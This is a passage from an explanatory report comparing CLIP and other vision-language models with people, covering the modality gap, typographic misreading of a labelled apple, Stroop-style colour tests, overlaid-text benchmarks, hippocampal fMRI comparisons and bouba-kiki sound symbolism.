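\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \right\rVert
$$

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives figures from which the size of the gap between CLIP's picture and caption embeddings can be estimated. For a standard set of captioned photographs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two pictures or between two captions, and about zero between a picture and a caption. The average picture embedding and the average caption embedding therefore each have a squared length of about 0.3 and are roughly at right angles, so the distance between them is about $\sqrt{0.3+0.3} \approx 0.77$. This is large for embeddings of length 1. After the researchers subtracted each side's average and rescaled, the similarities all averaged zero and the picture and caption regions lined up.

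Liang and colleagues traced the gap to how such networks start out. Even with random weights, each encoder's outputs fall within a narrow cone, and the two cones don't overlap. The contrastive objective then preserves the gap. Later papers dispute this. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that the gap appears even in networks that start without one, and attributes it mainly to an imbalance of information between pictures and captions, since a caption usually mentions only a little of what its picture shows. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains in an idealised setting without the proposed causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself.

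Researchers also disagree on whether the gap does any harm. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that the difference between the averages accounts for most but not all of the gap, and that in most earlier studies, attempts to remove the gap made CLIP worse at matching pictures with captions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes a similar finding, that moving the two regions closer together increases the training loss.

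The gap between image and text embeddings probably matters very little for the labelled apple. The handwritten note reaches CLIP as pixels, so a photograph of the word "iPod" lies on the same side of the gap as a photograph of an iPod. The offset also cancels when CLIP ranks captions. If every caption embedding is a common part $\mu$ plus its own part $d_i$, its score with a picture $v$ is $v\cdot\mu + v\cdot d_i$, and the first term is the same for every caption. The gap does help to explain why even a correct caption has a similarity of only about 0.25 with its picture.

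### Information that CLIP contains but may not use

Linear probes can overstate what a network can distinguish. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell pictures with an added word from the originals. It scored 1.0 on the area under the ROC curve, the measure Quian Quiroga's team used for neurons, where 1 is perfect separation. The attention of the single top-scoring head scored 0.887. But many of the originals already contained real writing, and the classifier classed them as pictures without text. It had learned to recognise the look of the pasted words. The probe that reads the printed word may have a similar flaw.

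The defences are better evidence, since they change CLIP's answers. They show that CLIP uses the written word and that the embedding still contains information about the object, but not that CLIP ever uses the difference between a thing's written name and the thing itself. In each defence, someone outside the network decides that writing should not count, then removes it or trains a caption to reduce its effect.

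The repaired models in *Dyslexify* name the apple correctly because the note's text has less influence on their answer, whereas a person can read the note and still name the apple. An encoder that treated names and things as the same kind of evidence would also improve if it were made nearly unable to read, so the improvement doesn't show that the repaired models distinguish the word from the object.

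A related result suggests that CLIP may contain the distinction without using it. CLIP often fails to distinguish a caption from a version with the same words in a different order, as if it treated the caption as a bag of words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) applied a single learned matrix to the caption embeddings, after which pictures matched their true captions noticeably better than the rearranged ones. The embeddings must therefore have already contained the information about which word goes with which, though CLIP's ordinary matching made little use of it.

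The swapped captions for the apple and the iPod differ in just this way, so a matrix like this one could help test whether the embedding records which of the two is the written word. None of these studies reports that test.

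## Comparisons with people: reading, interference and brain activity

People who can read find it very hard not to read printed words, and these words interfere with what they say about other things. The classic demonstration is the Stroop effect, which the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop published in 1935. He gave people 100 colour words printed in the wrong ink, such as "red" in blue, and timed how long they took to name the inks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from research on human perception, gives the average as 110.3 seconds, compared with 63.3 seconds for naming colours without words. The conflict slowed people by about half a second per item when they named the inks, but the wrong ink did not noticeably slow them when they read the words aloud.

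The usual explanation is that adults have practised reading so much that it has become automatic, while naming colours still takes some effort. Children who can't yet read show little interference, and the effect grows as their reading improves. Something similar may be true of CLIP, which learns to read late in training. This would be fairly easy to check with the model versions that Park and colleagues saved during training. If it is true, the early versions should classify an object correctly despite a misleading note, and the later ones should misclassify it.

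The apple labelled "iPod" is closer to a variant called the picture-word interference task. A person sees, for example, a drawing of an apple with the word "pear" printed across it and must name the drawing as quickly as possible. The conflicting word typically delays the answer by a few hundredths of a second to a little over a tenth, but people still give the right name nearly every time. A related word such as "pear" usually causes a longer delay than an unrelated one such as "chair". An "iPod" note should therefore slow a person down less than a "pear" note.

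*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses human data from a Stroop test in which people answered correctly 97.6% of the time when the word and the colour agreed and 92.5% of the time when they conflicted. People answered with the word in 4.2% of the conflicting cases.

### Coloured words and CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues ran a small version of Stroop's experiment. They had CLIP classify coloured words by the colour of the ink, and its error rate was very high. They pointed out that CLIP, unlike people, can't slow down to compensate. It does the same amount of computation for every picture, so a conflict can only show up as a wrong answer or a smaller margin for the right one.

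*Color in Visual-Language Models* repeats the test with 495,000 images. They show 11 colour names, each written in the ten other colours on nine backgrounds, with 500 variations in font, size and position. On a white background, CLIP gave the ink colour for 16.7% of the images and the colour the word named for 81.1%. On coloured backgrounds, it gave the ink colour for only 2.4%, less than the 9% or so expected from guessing among 11 colours. It gave the colour the word named for 59.5% and the background colour for 38.0%.

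The 59.5% comes from the best of five captions tested, "The word is written in {} font", where the braces stand for a colour. With "The text says {}", the share of answers that matched the written word rose to 85.2%, so CLIP does respond to whether a caption is about what the text says or about its colour. But the colour caption mostly moved answers to the background colour, which rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, while the ink colour rose only from 0.8% to 2.4%. CLIP seems to register that the caption is about a visible colour without connecting that colour to the letters.

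CLIP can also name the wrong colour when an image contains no writing. The researchers showed it a single shape on a plain background, with the caption template "The color of the object is {}". When both the shape and the background were brightly coloured, CLIP named the shape's colour 83% of the time. When the shape was black, white or grey and the background was coloured, it named the background's colour 99.8% of the time. Some of CLIP's errors on the Stroop test may therefore come from difficulty matching colours to the right parts of an image, rather than from reading.

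In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested interference between word and ink in both directions. They wrote ten colour names in each of ten inks and gave CLIP one set of captions about the word and another about the ink. On the 90 conflicting pictures, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink about 20% of the time. SigLIP-2, the successor to SigLIP, scored 100% and 5–6%. The word interfered with identifying the ink far more than the ink did with identifying the word, as Stroop found in people.

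They then scrambled the letters so that the picture no longer contained a colour word, but kept the font, size, position and ink the same. CLIP now gave the ink colour about 78% of the time. It also named the colour correctly when the text was too large to be read in the picture. So CLIP can detect the colour of letters, but a readable word overrides the answer. This helps the comparison with people, because it rules out the explanation that CLIP can't see the colour of thin strokes.

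Teker and colleagues measured the distance, as one minus cosine similarity, between CLIP's embeddings for every pair of pictures among ten plain colours, ten grey words and ten coloured words. Adding words to the plain colours increased these distances much more than adding colour to the grey words did. The researchers also changed the embeddings directly. Moving them along the direction for a word reliably changed CLIP's answer, while moving them along the direction for a colour was much less effective.

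The comparison of distances may exaggerate how weakly CLIP represents colour. Colour fills the whole image in the plain pictures but only the letters in the coloured words, so it was bound to have less effect there. The evidence is still consistent with the finding from defences against typographic attacks that the weaker cue remains in the embedding but the stronger one determines the answer.

### Colour units

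The researchers behind *Color in Visual-Language Models* also looked for units that respond to a colour both as a word and as a colour. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most strongly and calculated how much of this activity came from images with a particular colour label $c$:

$$
f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_{l} w_l}
$$

where $w$ is the unit's activity for an image, the top sum runs over the images with the label, and the bottom sum runs over all of them. Suppose a unit's five strongest images produce activities of 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and all but the last contain the word "red". Its index for the written word "red" is then 34/40, or 0.85.

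Some units had a high index for a colour wherever it appeared, and others had one only for a particular colour word, whatever colour it was printed in. A smaller group, which the researchers call multimodal colour units, had a high index for a colour's name, for letters in that colour and for backgrounds in that colour. Goh and colleagues found their multimodal neurons in the last layers, but these colour units appear in earlier ones. A colour is much simpler than a character such as Spider-Man, so a network may need fewer layers to connect it with its name.

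These units nearly meet the invariance criterion for colours and are some of the better evidence for the humanlike reading, but they are a minority. Most units that responded strongly in the Stroop test responded to either colours or writing, and units for particular colour words became more common in the deeper layers. This agrees with *Dyslexify* and similar work, which found that written words reach the embedding by partly separate routes.

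The study also reports that CLIP has slightly fewer colour-selective units than ordinary image classifiers. It suggests that CLIP was first trained on ImageNet, and that some of its colour units became reading units when it was then trained on web captions. That can't be the reason, because OpenAI trained CLIP from scratch. The web captions may have made colour less useful to CLIP.

### Tests of language and vision-language models

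Later tests allow a more direct comparison between models and people. Hou and colleagues gave 54 open language models a text version of the Stroop test and compared the results with the human data.

| | Correct when word and colour agree | Correct when they conflict | Answered with the word in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |
| 54 language models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |

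In the conflicting cases, about 84% of the models' mistakes were answers that gave the written word, compared with 56% of people's. Every model family did worse than people, though the gap was smaller for large models. Only people had a time limit, which made the task harder for them in that respect.

However, these models never saw a colour, because the test replaced the ink with a typed label. They had to report one word and ignore another. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogArena* that a Stroop test in plain text measures language comprehension and instruction following, whereas a coloured word on a screen also tests vision and selective attention. CogBattery's results are therefore good evidence that people and language models deal with conflicting information differently, but we can learn little from them about how a written word competes with other visual information.

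Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, ran a test much more like the labelled apple. They tested 47 vision-language models on 4,410 questions, about 70% of which used photographs of objects with a written label, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". An image-editing model made two versions of each photograph, with the wrong label and the right label in the same style and place, so only the wording differed. The wrong label lowered accuracy by 20 to 24 percentage points. On the same pictures, the models did better at questions about the text (82.0%) than at questions about the object (72.1%), and 35 of the 47 were clearly better on text.

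Colours produced a different result in Wang and colleagues' ordinary Stroop test, where 37 of 43 models were about equally good at naming the ink and reading the word. Teker and colleagues found a strong preference for the word in most of the six vision-language models they tested, but those models were older, and the question "What color is the word in this image?" is ambiguous. Kosmos-2 never named the ink. Only LLaVA named the ink more often than the word, doing so in 54.4% of the pictures where the two conflicted.

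### Less time for people, more for models

Comparing people with CLIP might be unfair because people can take their time. When psychologists make people answer at a set moment, accuracy depends strongly on how much time they have had. Wang and colleagues describe the usual pattern. People guess in the first 200 milliseconds. Between about 200 and 400 milliseconds, the misleading cue has a strong effect and can push accuracy below chance, and after that people resolve most of the conflict. So a person who has to name an ink color after a third of a second will often make the same kind of mistake as CLIP.

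Wang and colleagues argue that a model's size plays a role similar to the time a person has to answer. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones on ordinary conflicts. On their harder tests, which had two conflicts at once, small models were at chance throughout, while large ones did well when the cues agreed and fell below chance when they conflicted, as people do when they have to answer early. Averaged over all the models, accuracy on the harder tests was 63.4% without conflict and 29.7% with it.

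The drop below chance is fairly good evidence that the large models process the misleading cue, because a model that had learned nothing useful would stay at chance. But model size isn't really like viewing time, because the small and large models are different networks, often with different training data, whereas a person at 200 and at 600 milliseconds is the same person working on the same picture. Wang and colleagues also note that the largest models never recover fully on the harder tests, though people do if they have long enough.

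In other visual tasks, too, difficulty seems to slow people down and lead models to make more errors. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) includes a test with varying numbers of objects, some overlapping. The models were less accurate in the conditions that took people longer.

Extra instructions and reasoning help models somewhat, but unevenly. Qwen2-VL, the newest model in Teker and colleagues' comparison, named the ink color correctly in 60.0% of conflicting pictures when simply asked for it. When a longer instruction told it to ignore the written word, its accuracy fell to 31.1%. Across nine further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A person who understood the task wouldn't vary nearly this much, so any single figure is a risky measure of what the model can do.

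*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) describes a Stroop test in which the question is part of the picture. The best prompting method reduced the Stroop error rate to 4.0% on the easier pictures and 12.5% on the harder ones. In CogBattery's human data, people answer with the word about 4% of the time, but the tests differ, so the match with the easier pictures may be a coincidence. The results do suggest that good prompting can remove most of the errors in easy cases.

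Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that language models failed at the Stroop task as the list of words got longer. They attribute this to a lack of executive control, the human ability to hold on to a goal and suppress a competing response. TechRadar reports that they also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, on a smaller sample, and found only slight improvements. These models can reason before they answer, so this is some evidence that reasoning alone doesn't close the gap. The models are more than a year old, so the results may not apply to their successors.

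### Do people ever take the apple for an iPod?

People's mistakes in these experiments are slips. Someone who says "red" when the ink is blue doesn't believe the ink is red, and often corrects the answer a moment later. Similarly, someone who blurts out "iPod" on seeing the labelled apple still knows it's an apple.

One could argue that CLIP is no different. Its embedding still contains information about the apple, as the repaired models showed, but CLIP has no later stage that could correct its first answer. On this view, a CLIP classification corresponds to a person's first reaction, and CLIP lacks executive control. Psychologists use the Stroop test to measure this control, and they do not conclude from it that adults confuse the word "red" with the colour. By the same standard, CLIP's errors on the test are weak evidence that its concepts are foreign.

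But we have plenty of other evidence that people know the difference between a word and a colour. They can explain it, paint a red wall and look up "red" in a dictionary. CLIP gives us only similarities between pictures and captions, and when Teker and colleagues made the captions refer to the ink instead of the word, CLIP usually still chose the word. CLIP may not distinguish the two, or it may distinguish them but be unable to control which one it responds to. A more informative test would ask CLIP to choose between "the word blue in red ink" and "the word red in blue ink", because both captions contain the same words. Swapping the apple and the iPod in a caption would help for the same reason.

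People also adjust from one item to the next. Fernandez and colleagues list two well-established examples. People slow down after an error, and a conflict interferes less if the previous item also contained one. CLIP treats each picture separately, so it can't do either. This difference concerns how CLIP and people manage a series of tasks, not what they take an apple to be.

### Two texts in the same place

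Models can also differ from people in which text they manage to read. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces DecoyBench, a test of 300 images that each contain two overlaid English texts. Thin, sharp outlines form the letters of one text, and soft shading forms those of the other. In the example that gives the paper its title, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

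Ten people took part, and two read each image. At a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, they read the outlined text correctly 99.7% of the time, the shaded text 96.3% of the time, and both texts in 96.0% of the images. The researchers then tested six recent commercial models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models read the outlined text correctly in 80% to nearly 100% of the images, depending on the model and the instructions. None read more than 1% of the shaded texts, even when the instructions explained how the images worked and told them to disregard the outlines. Some produced a second text anyway, usually one unrelated to the shading.

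When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and neither people nor models could read the outlined text. The models read 94–100% of the shaded texts, and people read 98.7%. The models can therefore recognise shaded letters and fail only when sharp lines are present. People had no time limit and could squint or move away from the screen, which blurs the outlines much as shrinking the image does. A model that could resize the picture before reading it would probably do much better.

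DecoyBench is small and uses a single font. It shows that models and people pick up different information from the same picture, which might be due to how image encoders process fine and coarse detail. It doesn't directly test the error in the apple example, where a model mistakes the word "iPod" on a note for the object. Both layers of a DecoyBench image are writing, so a model that reports only "SORRY ROBOT" has read some of the words correctly. A model's result on the test therefore doesn't show whether it would mistake the apple for an iPod.

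### Brain scans and multimodal networks

If CLIP's units resemble concept cells, its embeddings might also match activity in the hippocampus, where those cells are found. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, tested this with existing brain scans of five people. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so the scans can't show individual concept cells, and the researchers looked for similarities in the overall pattern instead.

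The participants had seen each of 50 photographs 35 times. For every pair of photographs, the researchers calculated how different the patterns of brain activity were, which gives 1,225 numbers per person. They did the same with each network's representations of the photographs and measured how well the two sets of numbers correlated. The correlation is high if photographs that produce similar brain activity also have similar representations in the network. The method works even if no voxel corresponds to any unit.

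They compared networks trained on pictures with text (CLIP and three others, one of which also learned from sound), networks trained on pictures alone, and language models, which received a short caption naming each picture's category. The image networks all used the same basic design, ResNet-50, so the differences between them should come mainly from their training methods and data.

As a group, the multimodal networks matched the hippocampus significantly better than either the purely visual networks or the language models, and about as well as one could expect given the noise in the scans. People usually cite this result, which fits the idea that learning from both pictures and words leads a network to organise things more like the hippocampus does.

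The finding calls for caution because it depends on a tiny part of the hippocampus. Across the whole region, the five people's patterns didn't agree (the average correlation was −0.012), so the researchers used only the 30 most active voxels, the number at which agreement peaked. They argue that this can't favour any particular network because the selection didn't involve the networks, which seems right.

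The claim that the multimodal networks reached the limit set by the noise is also less impressive than it sounds, because the limit is lower in a noisier brain region. The researchers divided each network's correlation by the average correlation between participants. If participants' patterns correlated at only 0.05, to take an invented figure, a network would need a correlation of 0.05 to reach the limit.

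The difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 was not significant. Only the difference between the multimodal and visual groups was, and these groups contain closely related networks. The visual group includes three networks that differ in how strongly they were trained to resist small pixel changes, and three trained on restyled ImageNet pictures, so these aren't independent evidence about visual networks in general. The groups' training data also differ, but two of the multimodal networks learned from far fewer pictures than CLIP did, so the amount of data probably isn't the whole explanation.

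The most important limit for the question about concepts is that the participants saw only photographs. Concept cells are interesting because some also respond to a written name, which these scans cannot test. A network that learns from captions will tend to group pictures by the categories people mention, and the hippocampus may group them similarly because those categories matter to people. The match could therefore be real even if CLIP and the hippocampus treat names differently.

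## Sound symbolism: does a word's form carry meaning for these models?

Nearly all the words in typographic attacks and Stroop tests have meanings that a network could learn from captions. Psychologists also have a test that uses meaningless words. They show people a rounded shape and a spiky one and ask which is a "bouba" and which is a "kiki". Ramachandran and Hubbard, who made the test famous in 2001, reported that 95% of people called the spiky shape "kiki". Wolfgang Köhler had described the same preference in 1929 with the words "baluba" and "takete". This preference is the best-known example of sound symbolism, a non-arbitrary link between a word's form and its meaning.

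The bouba-kiki effect is useful for studying CLIP because it hardly ever appears in captions. CLIP can learn that "iPod" goes with iPods from captions that pair the two, but people don't write "bouba" under pictures of round things. If a network matched "bouba" and "kiki" with shapes as people do, it would share a human association that it had not been taught explicitly.

### Sound or letter shape?

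In *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) tested 917 speakers of 25 languages written in ten scripts. Each person heard recordings of the two words, one at a time, and chose one of the two shapes after each. The researchers counted a person as showing the effect only if both choices fitted it, and they estimated the average across languages at 72%. Two random choices would both fit 25% of the time, but the researchers used a stricter baseline of 50% because people who have given one shape to the first word may give the other to the second.

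The effect is widespread but not universal. It was reliably above 50% in 17 of the 25 languages. All the Swedish speakers showed it, but only 36% of the Romanian speakers did, and speakers of Mandarin Chinese and Turkish also fell below half. (Some of these groups were small, with 21 Swedish and 33 Romanian speakers.)

Readers might be matching shapes to a word's letters instead of its sounds, because "b", "o", "u" and "a" look rounder than "k" and "i". Ćwiek and colleagues describe an experiment by Cuskley and colleagues that varied the sounds of invented words separately from the angularity of their letters. When English speakers read the words, only the letters' angularity affected their answers. When they heard the words, both the sounds and the letters' angularity affected their answers.

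Letter shape seems to play a small part in the effect for spoken words. In the 25-language study, 75% of people whose languages use the Roman alphabet showed the effect, compared with 63% of the others, and the difference may be due to chance. The team also showed other people the words written in nine other scripts and had them judge, by appearance alone, which shape each word resembled. The Cyrillic words fitted the effect 76% of the time and the Thai words 45%, but these scores did not reliably predict how readers of each script answered when they heard the words. Most participants knew Roman letters, though, and only 55 had neither a first nor a second language that uses them.

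Studies of people who can't have learned the link from letters are therefore more informative. Himba speakers in Namibia who could not read showed the effect. So did people who had been blind from an early age and felt the shapes by hand, although earlier studies of blind people had not found it. Speakers of Syuba in Nepal and Hunjara in Papua New Guinea did not show it, perhaps because the test words contain sounds or sound combinations that their languages lack. The effect probably comes mostly from sound and partly from spelling.

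The size of the sound symbolism effect depends on the task. In *The influence of iconicity and autistic traits on novel word learning*, people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States learned new words for pictures. They were only slightly better at recognising words that fitted the pictured shapes than words that did not, by 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations. So we shouldn't expect a word's form to outweigh much else, even in people.

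### The first positive result

Alper and Averbuch-Elor were the first to report the effect in CLIP, in *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023). They built "sharp" words from the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x and the vowels e and i, and "round" words from b, d, g, m, n and l with o and u. Both classes could also use the vowel a. Every word had three syllables, with the first repeated at the end, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". Each class has 18 possible syllables, so it contains 18 × 18 = 324 words.

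To measure how sharp a word seemed to the model, they chose ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and ten such as "round" and "plump". Write $\hat{t}_a$ for the embedding of a caption containing adjective $a$, scaled to length 1. The direction from round to sharp is then

$$
w = \sum_{a \,\in\, \text{sharp}} \hat{t}_a \;-\; \sum_{a \,\in\, \text{round}} \hat{t}_a
$$

and an invented word's score is the cosine similarity between its own embedding and $w$. For CLIP, they embedded the word in a typed phrase, "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object", so this test compared text with text and involved no pictures. They also tested Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. For each word they had it make 50 pictures, and they averaged CLIP's embeddings of those pictures.

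A randomly chosen sharp word scored higher than a randomly chosen round word 77% of the time in CLIP and 74% of the time in Stable Diffusion, where chance is 50%. In a ranking of all 648 words, "kiki" came out 52 percentile points sharper than "bouba" in CLIP and 80 points sharper in Stable Diffusion. This two-word comparison depended on the wording, however. With the phrase "a kiki item" instead of the 3D rendering phrase, "bouba" came out 35 points sharper in CLIP. The result for the full set was steadier, at 75–84% across nine phrasings.

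Two checks on the generated pictures did not rely on CLIP's embeddings. A corner-detection program found 12.75 corners per picture for sharp words and 11.47 for round ones, a reliable difference of about 11%. The researchers also showed people pairs of pictures and asked which invented word had produced which. People were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba", but only 55% for other invented words.

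The paper also gives an "overall success probability" of 78% for the other words, which comes from a regression with a separate term for each question. Depending on how the researchers coded the questions, that number may describe only one question, so the 55% is the safer figure to use.

The models probably hadn't memorised the famous bouba-kiki experiment. The researchers found only 12 captions in LAION-2B that mentioned both "bouba" and "kiki", and Stable Diffusion produced nothing coherent when they prompted it for pictures of the effect.

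### Tests closer to the human task

People in these experiments look at shapes, so two later studies gave the models drawings. Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, used 17 pairs, each with a curved and a jagged shape. Nine pairs came from experiments with people. They made the other eight by joining ten random points inside a circle with smooth curves or straight lines. They tested CLIP, GPT-4o, BLIP2 and ViLT on captions of the form "The label for this image is loo", using 36 syllables such as "loo" and "kee".

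When they scored only the most probable syllable for each drawing, CLIP and GPT-4o showed the human pattern, though CLIP's result was barely significant. BLIP2 and ViLT did not show it. When they used the probabilities of all the syllables, which were not available for GPT-4o, CLIP leaned slightly in the expected direction, but not significantly. When asked for two-syllable words, GPT-4o answered "nohmoh" for 25 of the 33 drawings, 13 curved and 12 jagged.

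Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, then focused on two versions of CLIP, a ResNet and a vision transformer, using ten caption wordings. They counted a pair of drawings as matched only if CLIP gave a fitting label to both. With real adjectives such as "spiky" and "round", both versions matched roughly 80% of pairs. With invented words, including those built by Alper and Averbuch-Elor, both versions performed mostly at chance. CLIP tended to pick the same few labels whatever the drawing.

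Another test put the curved and jagged shapes side by side and used Grad-CAM highlighting to see which one each model matched to each word. The vision transformer picked the right shape for adjectives but not for invented words. The ResNet leaned towards the round shape even for adjectives, so its failure on invented words is only weak evidence that it lacks sound symbolism.

| Study | CLIP version | What it compared | Result for invented words |
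|---|---|---|---|
| Alper and Averbuch-Elor | OpenCLIP, ViT-H-14 | Typed words with typed adjectives | Sharp word scored higher in 77% of comparisons |
| Verhoef and colleagues | OpenAI's CLIP | Drawings with typed syllables | Human pattern in top choices, not in all probabilities |
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues | OpenAI's ResNet-50 and a vision transformer | Drawings with typed words | Mostly at chance, against about 80% for adjectives |

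### Why the studies disagree

The results probably differ mainly because Alper and Averbuch-Elor compared text with text in CLIP, while the later studies compared pictures with text. CLIP could place "kitaki" near "spiky" on its text side without placing it near a spiky drawing. If "spiky" itself lies near such drawings, "kitaki" would usually lie near them too, but its link to "spiky" is weak, and little of it may carry over. The choice of words doesn't explain the difference, since Kouwenhoven and colleagues included the earlier study's words. CLIP can also tell the shapes apart, because it matched the same drawings with real adjectives.

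The scoring method also affects whether CLIP appears to match sounds to shapes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round drawing has a similarity of 0.25 with "bouba" and 0.20 with "kiki", and a spiky drawing has 0.24 and 0.21. CLIP answers "bouba" both times, so a strict count of top choices scores the pair as a failure. But after CLIP multiplies the similarities by 100, the odds in favour of "bouba" are about 148 to 1 for the round drawing and only about 20 to 1 for the spiky one. The spiky drawing has moved CLIP towards "kiki", just as it moves people.

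This seems to be a problem in practice, because Verhoef and colleagues noticed that CLIP gave "bouba" a curiously high probability for both kinds of shape. Their analysis of all the probabilities should have detected such a shift, but it found nothing significant. With only 34 drawings, it could have missed a small effect.

The encoders differ too. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used a much larger one, trained on LAION-2B. None of the three studies ran the text comparison and the drawing test on the same encoder, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the method rather than the model. Size alone doesn't seem to produce the effect, since BLIP2 showed none despite having about 25 times as many parameters as the CLIP model that Verhoef and colleagues tested.

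### Word pieces and the spelling of real words

CLIP's text encoder receives text as a series of numbers, each standing for a piece of text from a fixed list of common strings. "Kitaki", for example, might be split into "kit" and "aki". The encoder doesn't receive sounds or letter shapes, so the angular look of a "k", which influenced English readers, can't affect it directly. Verhoef and colleagues also point out that the pieces may not evoke the same associations as the whole word, which could make a model fail for reasons unrelated to its concepts.

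The encoder can learn which strings tend to occur in words for which things. Ćwiek and colleagues cite a study by Sidhu and colleagues, which found that English nouns for round objects, such as "ball", "globe" and "balloon", are more likely to contain rounded vowels and consonants made with the lips than nouns for spiky ones, such as "spike" and "cactus". An encoder that picked up this regularity could extend it to invented words. It could also associate an invented word with a particular real word that it resembles. Alper and Averbuch-Elor note that "donudo" is reminiscent of "doughnut".

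The adjectives in their test make the problem worse. Nine of the ten round adjectives contain an "o" or a "u", compared with four of the ten sharp ones. Seven of the sharp adjectives contain an "e" or an "i", compared with two of the round ones. The invented words are divided the same way. Consonants can't explain the result like this, since the sharp adjectives contain more of the "round" consonants than of the "sharp" ones. But an encoder that placed words with similar vowels near each other could produce part of the result without representing shape. CLIP's text encoder does retain some information about spelling, as its success with random letter strings showed.

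Alper and Averbuch-Elor's own results suggest that spelling plays a part. They used the invented words to define a direction in CLIP's space and ranked about 5,500 real nouns along it. The round end included "butterball" and "gumdrop", but also "lord", "loudmouth" and "goddaughter". The sharp end included "shears", but also "asker" and "talkativeness". Words like "lord" and "asker" don't name round or sharp things, so they seem to be there because of their letters. Likewise, some units in CLIP's image encoder respond to things with similarly spelled names.

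The researchers also ran the test on four models trained only on text. The two larger ones scored 76% and 74%, about the same as CLIP, so the main result doesn't require training on pictures. The two smaller ones scored close to chance. When the researchers reversed the test and used the invented words to sort the twenty adjectives, CLIP scored 98% and the best text-only model scored 82%, so training on captioned pictures may add something.

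Not all the evidence supports the spelling explanation. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that language models show little of the sensitivity to word parts that governs how people process invented words. If this holds for CLIP's text encoder, the encoder may not generalise from spelling patterns as readily as the explanation requires. The Stable Diffusion pictures are also harder to explain by the vowels in the adjectives, since the pictures for the sharp words had more corners. But the difference was small, and the words' resemblance to real ones could account for it.

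### Japanese models

If the models learn sound symbolism from vocabulary, a language with a different vocabulary should give a different result. *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models* (Iida and Funakura, 2024) repeated the test with Japanese models. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, the expected effect did not appear, although Japanese has many sound-symbolic words and its speakers show one of the strongest bouba-kiki effects in the 25-language study.

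A likely reason is that some Japanese words reverse the expected pairing. The sound "p" usually goes with sharpness in these experiments, but Japanese has "pocha-pocha" for "chubby" and "puku-puku" for "puffing up". A model that learned from such words would associate "p" with roundness. Another possible explanation for the failure is that the scores did not measure shape properly, because the researchers found that the sharp and round directions in these models were too similar.

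Alper and Averbuch-Elor found positive results in Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian using a multilingual picture generator, with scores of 60–73%. The gap between "kiki" and "bouba" themselves was small in these languages, and in Finnish it was slightly reversed.

### Models that hear

Since the human effect depends on sound, a fairer test might use models that accept recordings. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, played 536 invented words to eight such models and asked how rounded and how pointed each one sounded. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47, where the highest achievable correlation was about 0.84. Three models showed no significant correlation. People's ratings depended mainly on spectral tilt, the balance of a sound's energy between low and high frequencies, which none of the models' ratings followed closely.

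Four of the models also accepted pictures. Their ratings of shapes correlated closely with people's (0.94 to 0.97), but three of them could not reliably match a recording of "bouba" or "kiki" with the right shape. One of the three always chose whichever shape came first in the question. The fourth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched both words perfectly, compared with 81% and 62% for people. But its ratings of unfamiliar words had a correlation of only 0.39 with people's, so Tsai and colleagues think it may have recognised the two famous words and recalled which shape goes with each.

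A general difficulty with these tests is that models may be drawing on what they saw in training. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) notes that models can learn about sounds from spelling patterns and written discussions of sound. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) covers 8,052 real sound-symbolic words in English, French, Japanese and Korean. Four language models labelled the words' meanings, and people then checked the labels. Tsai and colleagues object that models may remember real words, which is a good reason to test invented ones.

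### What success or failure would tell us about concepts

If CLIP matched invented words with drawings as people do, that would slightly support the humanlike reading. But the association, like many of CLIP's other resemblances to people, could have come from English.

A failure to show the bouba-kiki effect would mean that CLIP lacks an association most people have, not that its concept geometry is foreign. Speakers of Syuba and Hunjara did not show the effect either, and nobody concludes that they have foreign concepts of roundness. CLIP matched the drawings with "round" and "spiky" fairly well, so it seems to have the relevant concepts without connecting them to the forms of unfamiliar words. A consistent association that people find strange would be better evidence of a foreign geometry. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found mostly the same few labels for every drawing, so shape seems to have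 had little effect on the choice of label.

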